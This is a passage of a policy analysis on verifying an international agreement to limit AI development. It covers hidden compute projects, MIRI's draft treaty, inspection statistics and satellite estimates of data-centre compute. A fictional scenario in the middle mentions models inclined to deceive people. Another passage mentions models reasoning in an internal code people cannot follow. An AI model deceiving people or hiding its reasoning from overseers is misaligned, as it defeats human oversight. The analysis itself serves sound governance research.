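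A hidden project's starting point matters as much as its number of chips. Plan A describes hidden projects as much more worrying if the deal comes after AI has taken over most AI research, because a project would then have less progress left to make.

A hidden project's chips may also break before it finishes. One commenter in the discussion after the AI Futures Project's announcement guessed that most AI chips break after about five years of use. If that is right, a project that needs 18 years would have to replace its chips several times while inspectors tracked every new one.

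### The chance of discovery

The last column of the table uses a made-up discovery rate, because nobody has measured the real one. The same commenter thought it more than 70% likely that spies would uncover a covert project but gave no time limit. If the chance were exactly 70% over ten years, it would be about 11% a year, the rate in the table.

According to Plan A, other countries would very probably detect a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents even without new technology. In its scenario, better lie detectors and checks on data centres make governments very confident by 2040 that no hidden project exists. Larsen says members of the Plan A team had different intuitions about covert projects while writing it and remain very uncertain.

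If a government had a 20% chance of attempting a hidden project, the formula would give a risk of about 2% for a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents and 11% for one with 2.8 million. The 20% is invented, so the comparison between the two risks matters more than either number. Most of the risk comes from the upper end of the range of hidden compute, where a project moves too fast to be found in time if detection is slow. A government that wanted to lower the risk would therefore gain more from ruling out a diversion of several million H100-equivalents than from finding the last hundred thousand. The table somewhat overstates the difference because it applies the same rate of discovery to every row, although a larger project should be easier to find.

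### Leaked algorithms

The estimates above assume that the hidden project has to find its own methods. Under Plan A, it would get many of them from published work, because the plan requires developers to make all AI research public so that every government can see what the others are doing.

Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* measures a better method by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute a developer would need to get the same result without it. It quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying that frontier companies regularly find gains of about 1.2-fold, sometimes about twofold, and very occasionally about tenfold. A tenfold gain that the legitimate projects were forbidden to use would let 500,000 hidden chips do the work of 5 million. By the rule used in the table, that would cut the project's time from 18 years to about three.

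The proposal's main defence against hidden projects is to have legitimate projects advance through more compute and to hold back progress in methods. Ideas spread to hidden projects but chips do not, so hidden projects fall further behind when progress comes mostly from chips. Compulsory publication was also meant to discourage companies from paying for research that rivals could copy. Critics replied that companies still gain from being first with a method, even if everyone can read about it later. Romeo Dean, a co-author, accepted on a podcast that publication alone would not be enough and that regulators would have to be mainly responsible for slowing research.

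Some methods may also be of little use to a small project. The Epoch AI article starts from the hypothesis that the most important advances depend on large amounts of compute. But a hidden developer with half a million chips is small only compared with the rest of the world in 2029, so it might have enough compute to use most of these advances.

Stealing a trained model would help the project more than any published method, because the project could start where the leaders had stopped. In the scenario, both governments are confident by January 2030 that they can prevent theft of weights, and they let companies continue building stronger models only after that. Larsen says more research is needed on whether anyone could know this so early. He also wants a better way to limit how much a project could gain from distillation.

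### Whether superintelligence needs much compute

These figures would be much less useful if someone found a far more efficient way to build AI. One critic in the AI Futures Project's discussion thinks researchers will probably discover an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware, and that limits on giant data centres would not prevent this.

The human brain is the usual evidence that such an algorithm could exist. A common rough estimate is that running a brain takes about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, roughly what one H100 can perform. Thirty years of learning at that rate would take about 10²⁴ FLOP. The hidden project in the example could perform about 2,000 times that much in 100 days.

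The comparison with the brain is weaker evidence than it seems, because estimates of the brain's computing power vary by several factors of ten, a child starts with a brain that evolution has shaped over hundreds of millions of years, and nobody knows how to write an algorithm that learns as efficiently. Another participant in the discussion estimates that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of compute, which would make a breakthrough on small hardware unlikely. If the critic is right, a project too small for inspectors to notice would be enough, so they would learn little from the compute they could find.

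Even without a breakthrough, a hidden project will need less compute over time. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of an agreement to fail as a result. They think that inspectors could usually find a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody deliberately hid it, but that the chances drop sharply below that size. They cannot rule out that deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 would go unfound. If methods improve threefold a year, as Epoch AI estimated for early 2025, work that takes 500,000 chips today would take 10,000 in about three and a half years. Plan A would slow that improvement but could not stop it. Astral Codex Ten concedes that once a university's computers can train a dangerous AI, countries that do not trust each other can no longer make such a deal work, and expects universities to reach that point within a few decades.

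The critic would rather have governments restrict AI research itself, as the United States restricts what experts may publish about military radar and nuclear weapons. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, saw some benefit in this but also a drawback, because the public needs open research to judge whether AI is safe. Another participant objected that if American and Chinese officials oversaw a secret research programme together and it found an efficient algorithm, each government could run the algorithm without the other knowing.

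### Recognising the threshold

An outside observer who knew exactly how many chips a project had would still not know how close it was to superintelligence. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, and the amount changes whenever methods improve. The people running the project may not know how close they are either, since developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it after training.

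Even models that anyone can use are hard to compare, as the differing estimates of Kimi K2.6's lag show. Outsiders have no test results for a hidden model, so they have to infer its abilities from leaked documents, purchases or the behaviour of the government that owns it.

A participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion described a fictional case of how regulators might miss an important advance even when it happens in the open. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about training data that makes its chatbot smoother to use. The model also seems smarter to academics, though the standard tests don't show it. The American regulator has 200 staff and a queue of other complaints, and by the time it has spoken to its Indian counterpart, companies in Europe and America seem to have copied the method. A month later some test results suggest that the new models are more inclined to deceive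 people, but world leaders are busy with other matters. The story is plausible because nobody in it lies or breaks an obvious rule.

A treaty can spare inspectors from having to judge how capable a model is by setting its compute limit far below any plausibly dangerous level. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, for example, would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would exceed in little more than an hour. But governments deciding how urgently to act against a hidden project would still want to know how much time they had, and they could not work that out from a violation of such a low limit.

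### Letting open compute grow or freezing it

Under Plan A, the world's stock of AI compute would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. If a hidden project could not obtain new chips, its share of that stock would fall from 0.25% to a few thousandths of one percent by 2033 and keep shrinking. If it did build something dangerous, it would face far more AI systems controlled by other governments.

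The AI Futures Project also prefers compute for safety reasons. Developers with plenty of chips can use very large models that reason in readable text, while those with few would be tempted to build smaller models that reason in an internal code people cannot follow.

Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, thinks this plan could increase the danger it is meant to reduce. His *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) compares it to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills the streets with wooden buildings. The extra chips do no harm while the deal lasts, but if it broke down, any government or company that held them could start an intelligence explosion at once. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times more compute makes the explosion about five times faster. A hundredfold increase would make it 25 times faster, and a ten-thousandfold increase about 600 times faster.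 An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

Compute is only part of what would let a hidden project move fast. Companies would publish methods that a consortium of governments then judged too dangerous to use, and a government that broke the deal could use them all immediately. The number of countries and companies able to use them would also rise through the 2030s.

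One reader objected to the arithmetic because some research steps take a fixed time however many chips a project has, since researchers must wait for one result before planning the next trial. This is a good objection to "less than a day", but it weakens the main argument less. An explosion that took two months instead of a year would still give other governments very little time.

The proposed answer to this problem is a threat called mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would stop working if they didn't receive regular encrypted messages from China. China would put its own data centres in Canada on the same terms. If either side cheated, the other could destroy the cheater's compute.

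Davidson doubts that a government would detect cheating and respond within days, and doubts even more that it would choose to respond. The fear of retaliation that makes nuclear deterrence work would here stop a government from punishing a cheat, because it would expect to lose its own data centres in return. The plan also places factories and robots where the other side can destroy them, so carrying out the threat would wreck much of the world economy. China would have a further reason to hesitate, because by 2040 it would have about half as much compute as the United States, but only a tenth as much if both sides lost everything except their stored chips.

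The alternative is to freeze the number of chips and let capabilities rise slowly through better methods. If such a deal collapsed, the world would have far less compute to race with. The drawback is that better methods leak to hidden projects, whose share of the world's compute stays the same. To counter this, Davidson suggests tightening security, favouring methods that work only at large scale, and designing legitimate chips and software so closely together that the software runs badly on other chips. He leans towards starting with a chip freeze, partly because it keeps more options open, but is not sure it is safer. Larsen agrees that limits on chips would be easier to enforce than Plan A's limits on methods.

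A participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion proposed going further and dismantling the chip industry, destroying many of the existing chips along with the factories and machines that make them. The participant estimated that rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years. A member of the project answered that this would make hidden chips more valuable. A covert project with 100,000 chips would have little effect under Plan A, but in a world without a chip industry it might be the most advanced AI project. By 2040 it could have improved its methods ten- or a hundredfold and be a few years from having AI do all its research. The proposer replied that a secretly built AI would be more dangerous under Plan A, because it could take over some of the vast data centres and robot factories that the plan creates. Without them, it would have to build an army from scratch, where others could see it.

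Letting compute grow protects better against a hidden cheat, while freezing it protects better if the whole deal collapses. The arms-control record suggests that collapse deserves at least as much attention. Astral Codex Ten notes that the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades before they lapsed in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A hidden project with 0.25% of the world's compute would probably need longer than the Iran deal survived, even if one important method leaked to it. That favours a limit on chips, at least in the early years of an agreement, provided governments can also keep the best methods from spreading.

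## What a project would be forbidden to do, and how much doubt an agreement can bear

A limit on chips or methods will last only if each government can tell whether the others are keeping it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) defines verification as checking that all parties follow agreed rules, so negotiators have to choose a rule that can be checked. A ban only on building superintelligence would be a poor choice, because a breach might become obvious only after a project had succeeded. Inspectors need a rule covering an earlier step that outsiders can observe.

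### Four kinds of rule

The most direct rule would limit what an AI system can do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley that wants to halt work on superintelligence, would prefer this in principle. But MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that a model's abilities become clear only after training, when it may be too late. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a government could not convince others that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model, because weights are easy to copy.

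Outsiders would also have no outward sign of a model's behavior to measure. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which had an identical first stage. Inspectors told the two apart by the neutrons they gave off. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) contrasts this with a model's weights, which give off no such signal.

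A compute cap limits the size of a training run rather than what the trained model can do. A developer can calculate a run's total FLOP before it starts, and outsiders can find and monitor the chips. MIRI considers compute a rough guide to capability, at least while methods stay the same. But methods improve, and a cap on training does not limit the ability that reasoning models gain by running for longer.

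Governments could also allow large training runs but require advance notice. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach AI negotiators, Daley (2026) uses as a test case an agreement under which the United States and China may train above a set size only if they declare the run and accept monitoring. Both could go on developing AI with less fear of being surprised. The agreement appeals to both only if neither expects a small lead to become permanent, because a leading country that expected this would lose by giving warning. The agreement would not stop a declared superintelligence project.

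A ban on certain research would deal with the main weakness of a compute cap, which is that the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling. Barnett cites estimates that it falls by between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. If a cap held every training run to 10²⁴ FLOP, 1/500 of the compute Grok 4 took, a legal run would match Grok 4 after about 5.7 years at the slowest rate (ln 500 / ln 3) and about 18 months at the fastest.

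Research is much harder to watch than chips. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that any capacity sufficient to break an agreement must be under control. For a compute cap, that capacity is a building full of chips, but for a research ban it may be a few people with a good idea. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such a ban, but takes no position on which research should be forbidden.

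NIPP, an American defence policy think tank, doubts that arms control suits AI at all. Arms control counts and caps weapons, while AI is a general-purpose technology and states compete over chips, factories, talent and energy. This is a strong objection to capping AI in general, but a weaker one to capping very large training runs, because few organisations can carry them out.

### The agreement drafted at MIRI

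*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out a draft agreement that combines a compute cap, prior declaration and a research ban. No government has adopted it. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all states, and a technical body would run the checks.

| Activity | Rule |
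|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² FLOP | Free, with no report |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed after advance declaration and approval, under monitoring, with approved methods only |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Fine-tuning with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Running models that already exist | Allowed |
| Owning more than 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster | Allowed only in a declared and monitored facility |
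| Making new AI chips | Allowed if inspectors can track them from the factory |
| Research that would bring superintelligence closer or weaken the checks | Monitored or banned |

The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as safety tests, self-driving cars and medicine. A developer who wanted to train a model using between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to submit the code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then both have to approve the run in writing.

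States would have 120 days to move every covered cluster into declared facilities and list its chips in a register, which they would update at least every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Private owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Chips would count as one cluster if they were in the same place, worked together, or exchanged data between machines at more than 25 gigabits a second.

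The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody could safely test for that ability, the draft treats any unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Inspectors would therefore not have to prove what a developer intended.

The restricted research includes research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, training spread across unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this research to ban. Nobody could fund, teach, host or publish banned research, but work on particular uses such as medical diagnosis would stay legal. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, follow where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the top AI companies employ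 only about 5,000 researchers. They concede that a few people working on a different approach with ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

Any member could also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and could receive at most 20 such visits a year. But the ruling council would have to approve each visit unanimously, and its only members at first would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory.

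An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared online with Yudkowsky and Soares's book. It proposed a council of 15 states that could order inspections by majority vote, and it treated a training run as approved if the agency did not respond within 30 days. Its *Article IX* also included monitoring researchers' whereabouts, which the later version dropped. The later version's changes give the two leading powers more control, which may make them more likely to join, but also make it easier for either power to obstruct the checks.

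### What the draft costs and misses

Many models already on the market used more compute than the cap allows. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and MIRI estimates that a run at the limit would cost about a million dollars, so the ban would stop companies far from the frontier. Scher and colleagues accept that the world would lose useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, and governments could abuse their new surveillance powers. They answer that a superintelligence controlled by one company would concentrate power far more than the agreement would.

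The low limit allows for uncertainty about how much compute superintelligence needs and makes small breaches less dangerous. At 8-bit precision and half its peak speed, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. An undeclared but legal cluster of 16 would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. A hidden cluster of 1,000, well below the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten think searches become unreliable, would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in four months, 10²⁶ in three years and 10²⁷ in 32 years. Inspectors could miss such a cluster for a long time without disaster if superintelligence needs 10²⁷ FLOP, but only for about four months if it needs 10²⁵.

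The fine-tuning limit has less room for error. Sixteen H100s would reach 10²³ FLOP in about ten weeks, so a group could break this rule with a cluster it would not have to declare. MIRI admits that clusters this small probably cannot be monitored reliably. The draft, which Scher and colleagues wrote to prevent superintelligence rather than everyday misuse, also does little about criminals. The $500 fine-tuning run in the earlier example would use about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP and need no permission.

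If research continued, the 16-chip limit would soon become unsafe. Even at the slower rate of a threefold improvement each year, it would have to fall to a single H100 after ln 16 / ln 3 ≈ 2.5 years to give the same protection. A commenter on MIRI's explanation of the limits thinks 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 27 hours on one H100, might be enough for superintelligence, and wants a plan that does not depend on enforcing a limit that low.

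The permission to run existing models is the most outdated part of the agreement. Scher and colleagues justified it by arguing that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much. That is no longer true, so a developer could make progress by running models it already has. Barnett warns that once AI can do the research, limits aimed at human researchers become far less effective, and governments have to monitor how people run models as well as how they train them. An agreement signed today would need stricter rules than this one.

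### How much doubt is adequate

No inspection system catches every breach. Verification is adequate when governments judge the remaining risk of serious, undetected cheating low enough to accept. Technical experts can estimate the risk, but how much to accept is a political decision.

Daley illustrates this with the early 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. The United States asked for seven a year, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three. These numbers came from how much uncertainty each government would tolerate, not from seismologists, and the Soviet Union also had to consider that inspectors might spy.

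Suppose, for illustration, that seismographs recorded 50 ambiguous tremors a year and inspectors chose among them at random. Seven inspections a year would give a 14% chance of catching one secret test, and three would give 6%. If a state carried out five secret tests, the chance of catching at least one would be 53% with seven inspections a year and 27% with three. One government might think 27% enough to deter cheating while another thought 53% far too low, and seismology could not settle the disagreement.

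The talks failed, though the number of inspections was not the only dispute. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the only kind that required on-site inspections.

Politicians can also exploit the doubt that remains. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which describes a dispute over muffling underground nuclear tests by setting them off in large cavities. The method could work, but how well depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a test ban chose assumptions that made cheating look easy, while supporters stressed how difficult it would be and what a cheater would risk. Daley expects a similar fight over a compute cap. Governments will have to decide how large a hidden run inspectors must be able to find, how reliably and how soon.

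What a project would be forbidden to do, and how much doubt an agreement can bear, depend partly on what a party could gain by cheating. In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, the more a state expects to gain by racing alone, the surer it must be that its rival is holding back before it will do the same. States have often accepted very little assurance. Researchers at Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40% of arms-control agreements have no oversight, and called this a political choice.

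### What a warning sign is worth

Inspectors can also suspect the wrong people. Suppose that intelligence agencies list 1,000 sites in one country that might contain hidden AI chips, and that 1 in 50 really does. An unexplained power draw shows up at 90% of the real sites and 5% of the innocent ones. These numbers are invented, but they describe what looks like a good test. It would flag 18 of the 20 real sites and 49 of the 980 innocent ones, so the chance that a flagged site is real is:

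18 / (18 + 49) ≈ 27%

Most flagged sites are innocent because innocent sites far outnumber real ones. Now suppose that the agencies also look for purchase records linking a site to missing chips, and that they find such records for 50% of real sites and 5% of innocent ones. The records are ten times as likely to turn up for a real site, so finding them raises the chance that a flagged site is real to 79%.

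| Sites | Real | Innocent | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| With an unexplained power draw | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| With the power draw and the records | 9 | 2 or 3 | 79% |

The calculation works only if the two signs are independent. Waste heat would add almost no evidence beyond the power draw, because any building that uses a lot of electricity gives off a lot of heat. A secret but lawful military computing centre would show both signs.

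With 20 challenge inspections a year, visiting all 67 sites with an unexplained power draw would take more than three years. If inspectors also waited for purchase records, they could finish in one year but would never visit 11 of the 20 real sites. Governments have to choose between accusing more innocent states and missing more cheats. A state with nothing to hide cannot prove its innocence, because no number of clean inspections rules out a hidden site elsewhere. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this uneven burden of proof among the main challenges.

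### Why more assurance exposes more secrets

More access for inspectors would reduce the doubt, but Daley argues that it could also make an agreement harder to reach. Daley builds on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's finding that the access one state needs for reassurance can reveal weaknesses it could exploit in a war. The problem is worst where permitted and forbidden work happen in the same place. Missile silos are large, fixed and fairly easy to recognise from outside, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

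AI data centres fall in between. They are easy to see, but the same chips may serve customers, researchers and spies. Inspectors checking the size of a training run could also learn how fast a country can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. Better analysis doesn't solve this, because AI tools that can spot a forbidden run can also infer other things from the same data, and a rival can store the data until it has better tools.

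Daley describes the result as a loop. A state that fears spying gives inspectors less information, so its rival is less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying.

In the earlier version of the MIRI draft, the agency would keep what it learned about declared runs to itself unless it found a violation, while in the later version it would pass everything to Washington and Beijing. That would give each government more assurance but also show it more of the other's secrets. Those secrets would be worth less than they are now, because the declared runs would be small and use only approved methods. The loop would probably be worse under Daley's test case, in which inspectors would be watching the most advanced runs in the world.

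Rivals have sometimes accepted very intrusive checks. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could watch the gates of certain missile plants around the clock, and weigh or sometimes x-ray any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. They could not go inside the plant, so they could check whether a missile had left without learning much else. Daley calls this quality filterability, meaning that inspectors get the answer they need and the inspected state can check what else they collected. Whether similar checks would work at a data centre, against a determined state, is still conjecture.

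Daley also wants the two sides' experts to test monitoring methods together before their governments settle into fixed positions. An international Group of Scientific Experts did this for the 1996 test-ban treaty, but its work took two decades. Daley thinks AI needs much shorter rounds of testing.

### Worst cases and deadlines

Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay written with James McKeon, argues that better instruments may not be enough to verify an AI agreement, because the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political. Panda, a nuclear policy analyst, also thinks that AI writers often confuse two kinds of nuclear verification. IAEA safeguards apply within a state, while arms-control treaties let states check each other's compliance with negotiated limits. A ban on superintelligence would need both, because governments would have to control their own companies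 and convince their rivals that they were doing so. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is the harder and more urgent task.

Panda warns above all against planning for the worst case. The more harm a technology could do, the harder it is for governments to dismiss the most frightening possibility, and fear of a Soviet first strike never entirely left American planning. Superintelligence lends itself to the same kind of thinking. But rejecting every imperfect agreement would leave governments with no inspections and more projects to worry about. Governments should compare the doubt that remains under an agreement with the doubt they would have without one.

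Panda also stresses that definitions are tedious but critical. For example, the 25-gigabit limit in the MIRI draft helps determine whether a group of machines counts as one covered cluster or several small ones that nobody has to declare.

An agreement that is adequate when governments sign it may not stay adequate. The INF Treaty's inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. When the United States and Russia later accused each other of violations, they could rely only on their own satellites and other intelligence, according to RUSI's *The Role of Verification in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Dispute*. The United States withdrew in 2019.

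An AI agreement could become inadequate much faster. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause on frontier AI between a leader and a follower. The two can sustain it as long as the monitoring needed to deter secret work costs neither side more than it gains from cooperating. If the world's compute keeps growing during the pause, a secret project can reach the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves others less time to respond. In one example, the pause can last 18.9 months. Verified safety research by both sides extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. These durations depend on the example's assumptions, but the mechanism is a further reason to limit chip production during a pause.

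The MIRI draft would let the two leading powers do that. The head of the technical body could also tighten the compute limits immediately in an emergency, but the tighter limits would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved them.

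## Finding undeclared data centres and chips

Inspectors can visit only the sites they know about. To find the rest, a government has to look for what a large AI project needs, such as electricity, cooling, chips and staff. Commercial satellites photograph some of these, but others can be found only through factory records or insiders.

### What satellites show

Data centres turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and AI chips produce so much that the cooling equipment usually has to stand outside the building or on its roof. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, gives this as a main reason why outsiders can find large sites. Epoch AI looks for a combination of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators beside the building, and an electrical substation nearby. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking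 Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a building of similar size with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

Identifying these features requires images with pixels covering 50 centimetres or less, and seeing the small fans on some cooling units requires pixels covering less than 30 centimetres. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Photographing all of China once would therefore cost at least $144 million, and probably several times more at the resolution needed. Free images are coarser, but good enough to show cleared land and new roofs.

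Analysts therefore usually start from a tip. Epoch AI first heard of Amazon's data centres in Mississippi from the New York Times. Its researchers scanned Madison County for freshly cleared land, zoomed in on the large new buildings, and recognised them because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana. Analysts looking for a secret project would not have a news story to start from.

Images also miss sites that nobody is trying to hide. Substations in hot countries are often indoors, as are many water-cooled chillers, and some Amazon data centres have no obvious cooling equipment outside. Smaller data centres may occupy ordinary buildings in cities. Epoch AI warns that the many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of compute. On December 3 its database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute, and most of the rest is probably at ordinary sites that its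 researchers have not yet located.

Thermal images can help show whether a building is in use, but they cannot distinguish a data centre from a factory that uses as much power. Epoch AI sometimes gets these images from drones, which a foreign government would need permission to fly.

### From cooling units to chips

Once analysts have found a site, they can estimate its compute in stages. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and measures their fans. From the specifications of hundreds of commercial products, it has worked out how much heat a unit of a given type and size can remove. A Google building in Omaha, for example, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model puts their capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists the flow of cooling water as 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's convention, every three gallons a minute carry away 4,396 watts of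 heat:

(144,480 ÷ 3) × 4,396 W ≈ 212 megawatts

The next stage is IT power, the electricity that the computing equipment itself draws. It is a little lower than the cooling capacity, because lighting and power supplies also give off heat. Epoch AI then works out how many chips that power could run:

IT power = cooling capacity ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × 1.74)

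The factor of 1.74 accounts for the rest of the server, the network and other equipment. Epoch AI uses it for most non-Nvidia chips. The last step converts the chips to H100-equivalents.

The model's power estimates have ranged from 77% to 118% of the available reference figures. Epoch AI expects about 80% of estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Some errors have been larger. When its researchers mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

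Analysts usually guess the type of chip from outside evidence. Epoch AI looks at which chips the owner was buying about a quarter before the building opened and assumes those were installed. Two buildings with the same cooling fans can hold very different amounts of compute, so a wrong assumption about the chips can make the estimate very inaccurate.

### Huawei's site at Horinger

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026) applied this method to a campus in Inner Mongolia that is one of the largest AI data centres in China. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. The northern zone has far fewer cooling towers than the others, so Cottier and Bye concluded that it probably holds no powerful AI chips and analysed only the four buildings in the other two zones.

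| Stage | Estimate | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Power the cooling could support | 286 megawatts | Satellite images and the cooling model |
| Power allowing for empty racks | 216 megawatts | A reported occupancy rate of about 76% for the area |
| Power in the three buildings already running | 170 megawatts | Signs of operation in the images |
| Chips in those buildings | 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B | Huawei's estimated sales, with a four-month delay |
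| Compute | 81,000 H100-equivalents (36,000–141,000) | Huawei's figures for chip speed |

Small details in satellite images suggest that the site is operating. One image shows what looks like water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans have coloured "ghosts" because the blades move in the short time between the satellite's recording of one colour and the next. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a dated record of the site, also notes cars parked in front of one building. The fourth building looked complete in August but showed no sign of running, and Epoch AI expects it to open in late December.

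Two other measurements support the power figure. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch AI compared its figure of 286 megawatts with the capacities of the site's substation (304 megawatts) and backup generators (230 megawatts). The chip estimate is also plausible, since it amounts to about 11% of the 910C chips Huawei had sold by the end of March.

Cottier and Bye put Horinger at about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American site, which implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lists 1.5 million elsewhere, which would lower Horinger's share to about 5%. Either figure is better evidence of China's shortage of chips than of what the site could do. Running at half their peak speed for 100 days, 81,000 H100s would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP with 16-bit numbers, which is 70% of the compute used to train Grok 4 and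 350 times the limit in MIRI's draft agreement. Inspectors enforcing such a limit would have to find sites far smaller than Horinger.

The images showed builders clearing land in October 2023, 20 months before the first building started running in June 2025. But Horinger was never a secret. Huawei announced the project, officials held a ceremony when work began, and the local government published a notice when it accepted one of the buildings. The study is therefore good evidence that analysts can measure a site they know about, but much weaker evidence that they could find a hidden one.

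### What the images leave open

AI compute researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the power they use. The Federation of American Scientists replies that images are still useful for checking construction and making broad estimates of capacity. It found differences between what companies had announced and what was visible on the ground at two sites, in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis.

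Horinger gives some support to both views. The cooling equipment constrains the power estimate fairly well, but the chip estimate assumes that Huawei filled its own data centre with its own chips. According to figures that Xataka attributes to the research firm SemiAnalysis, Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing per watt as Huawei's. A project that smuggled in those chips and filled the three buildings with them would look the same from above, but its 170 megawatts would support about 200,000 H100-equivalents, well above the top of Cottier and Bye's range.

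Images cannot identify a site's users either. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* covers another campus in Inner Mongolia, with an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents, and says only that ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses the chips. The same chips could be used to train a frontier model, answer customers' questions or do work for the army. Huawei's documents describe the servers at Horinger as suitable for both training and inference.

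Company accounts sometimes help identify who uses a data centre. ChinaTalk thinks ByteDance is the main tenant of two large data centres in Johor, Malaysia, because their owner gets 69% of its revenue from "a global technology company with a leading short-form video platform". This is a reasonable inference, but the accounts do not show what the customer does there.

### Permits, power and purchases

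American data centres need air-quality permits for their backup generators. The applications often give the number and size of the generators, and sometimes include blueprints and the owner's name. Total generator capacity used to be a good guide to a site's peak demand, but the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup capacity than their peak demand. Permits can also be out of date, many places do not publish them, and a secret government project could operate without one.

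An undeclared data centre still needs electricity. A site drawing 100 megawatts is a large customer for any grid, so the grid's operator will know about it. An outside government usually will not, unless the host country shares the grid's records or spies obtain them. A site with its own power plant would not appear in those records, but the plant would be visible and would need a supply of fuel.

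Even the ordinary data centres of a large country are hard to count. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) mapped more than 1,000 Chinese facilities, AI and otherwise, with a combined capacity of over 24 gigawatts, and found that published estimates of the total differed by a factor of 15. Horinger's 170 megawatts is about 0.7% of the mapped capacity, so a site of that size would be easy to miss among the others if it had no distinctive cooling equipment.

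Purchasing records can show what a buyer wants before a building opens. Global Times' *Can China's chips power its AI boom?* describes a tender by China Telecom for an estimated 5,248 AI servers. The state-owned newspaper argues that such notices make China's AI construction "far from opaque", and dismisses talk of large-scale smuggling as absurd. But tenders cover only what buyers choose to publish, and they don't always support Beijing's account. McFaul and Bresnick found a military laboratory asking for banned Nvidia chips in similar documents.

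### Counting chips instead of searching for buildings

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data centres, but expect chips to be the more reliable target. Inspectors would have only a few chip factories to watch, while a secret data centre could be almost anywhere. Chips are also more directly tied to the training that an agreement restricts, since a data centre can't train anything without them. As developers get better at training one model across several sites, the size of a single building becomes a poorer guide to what they are doing.

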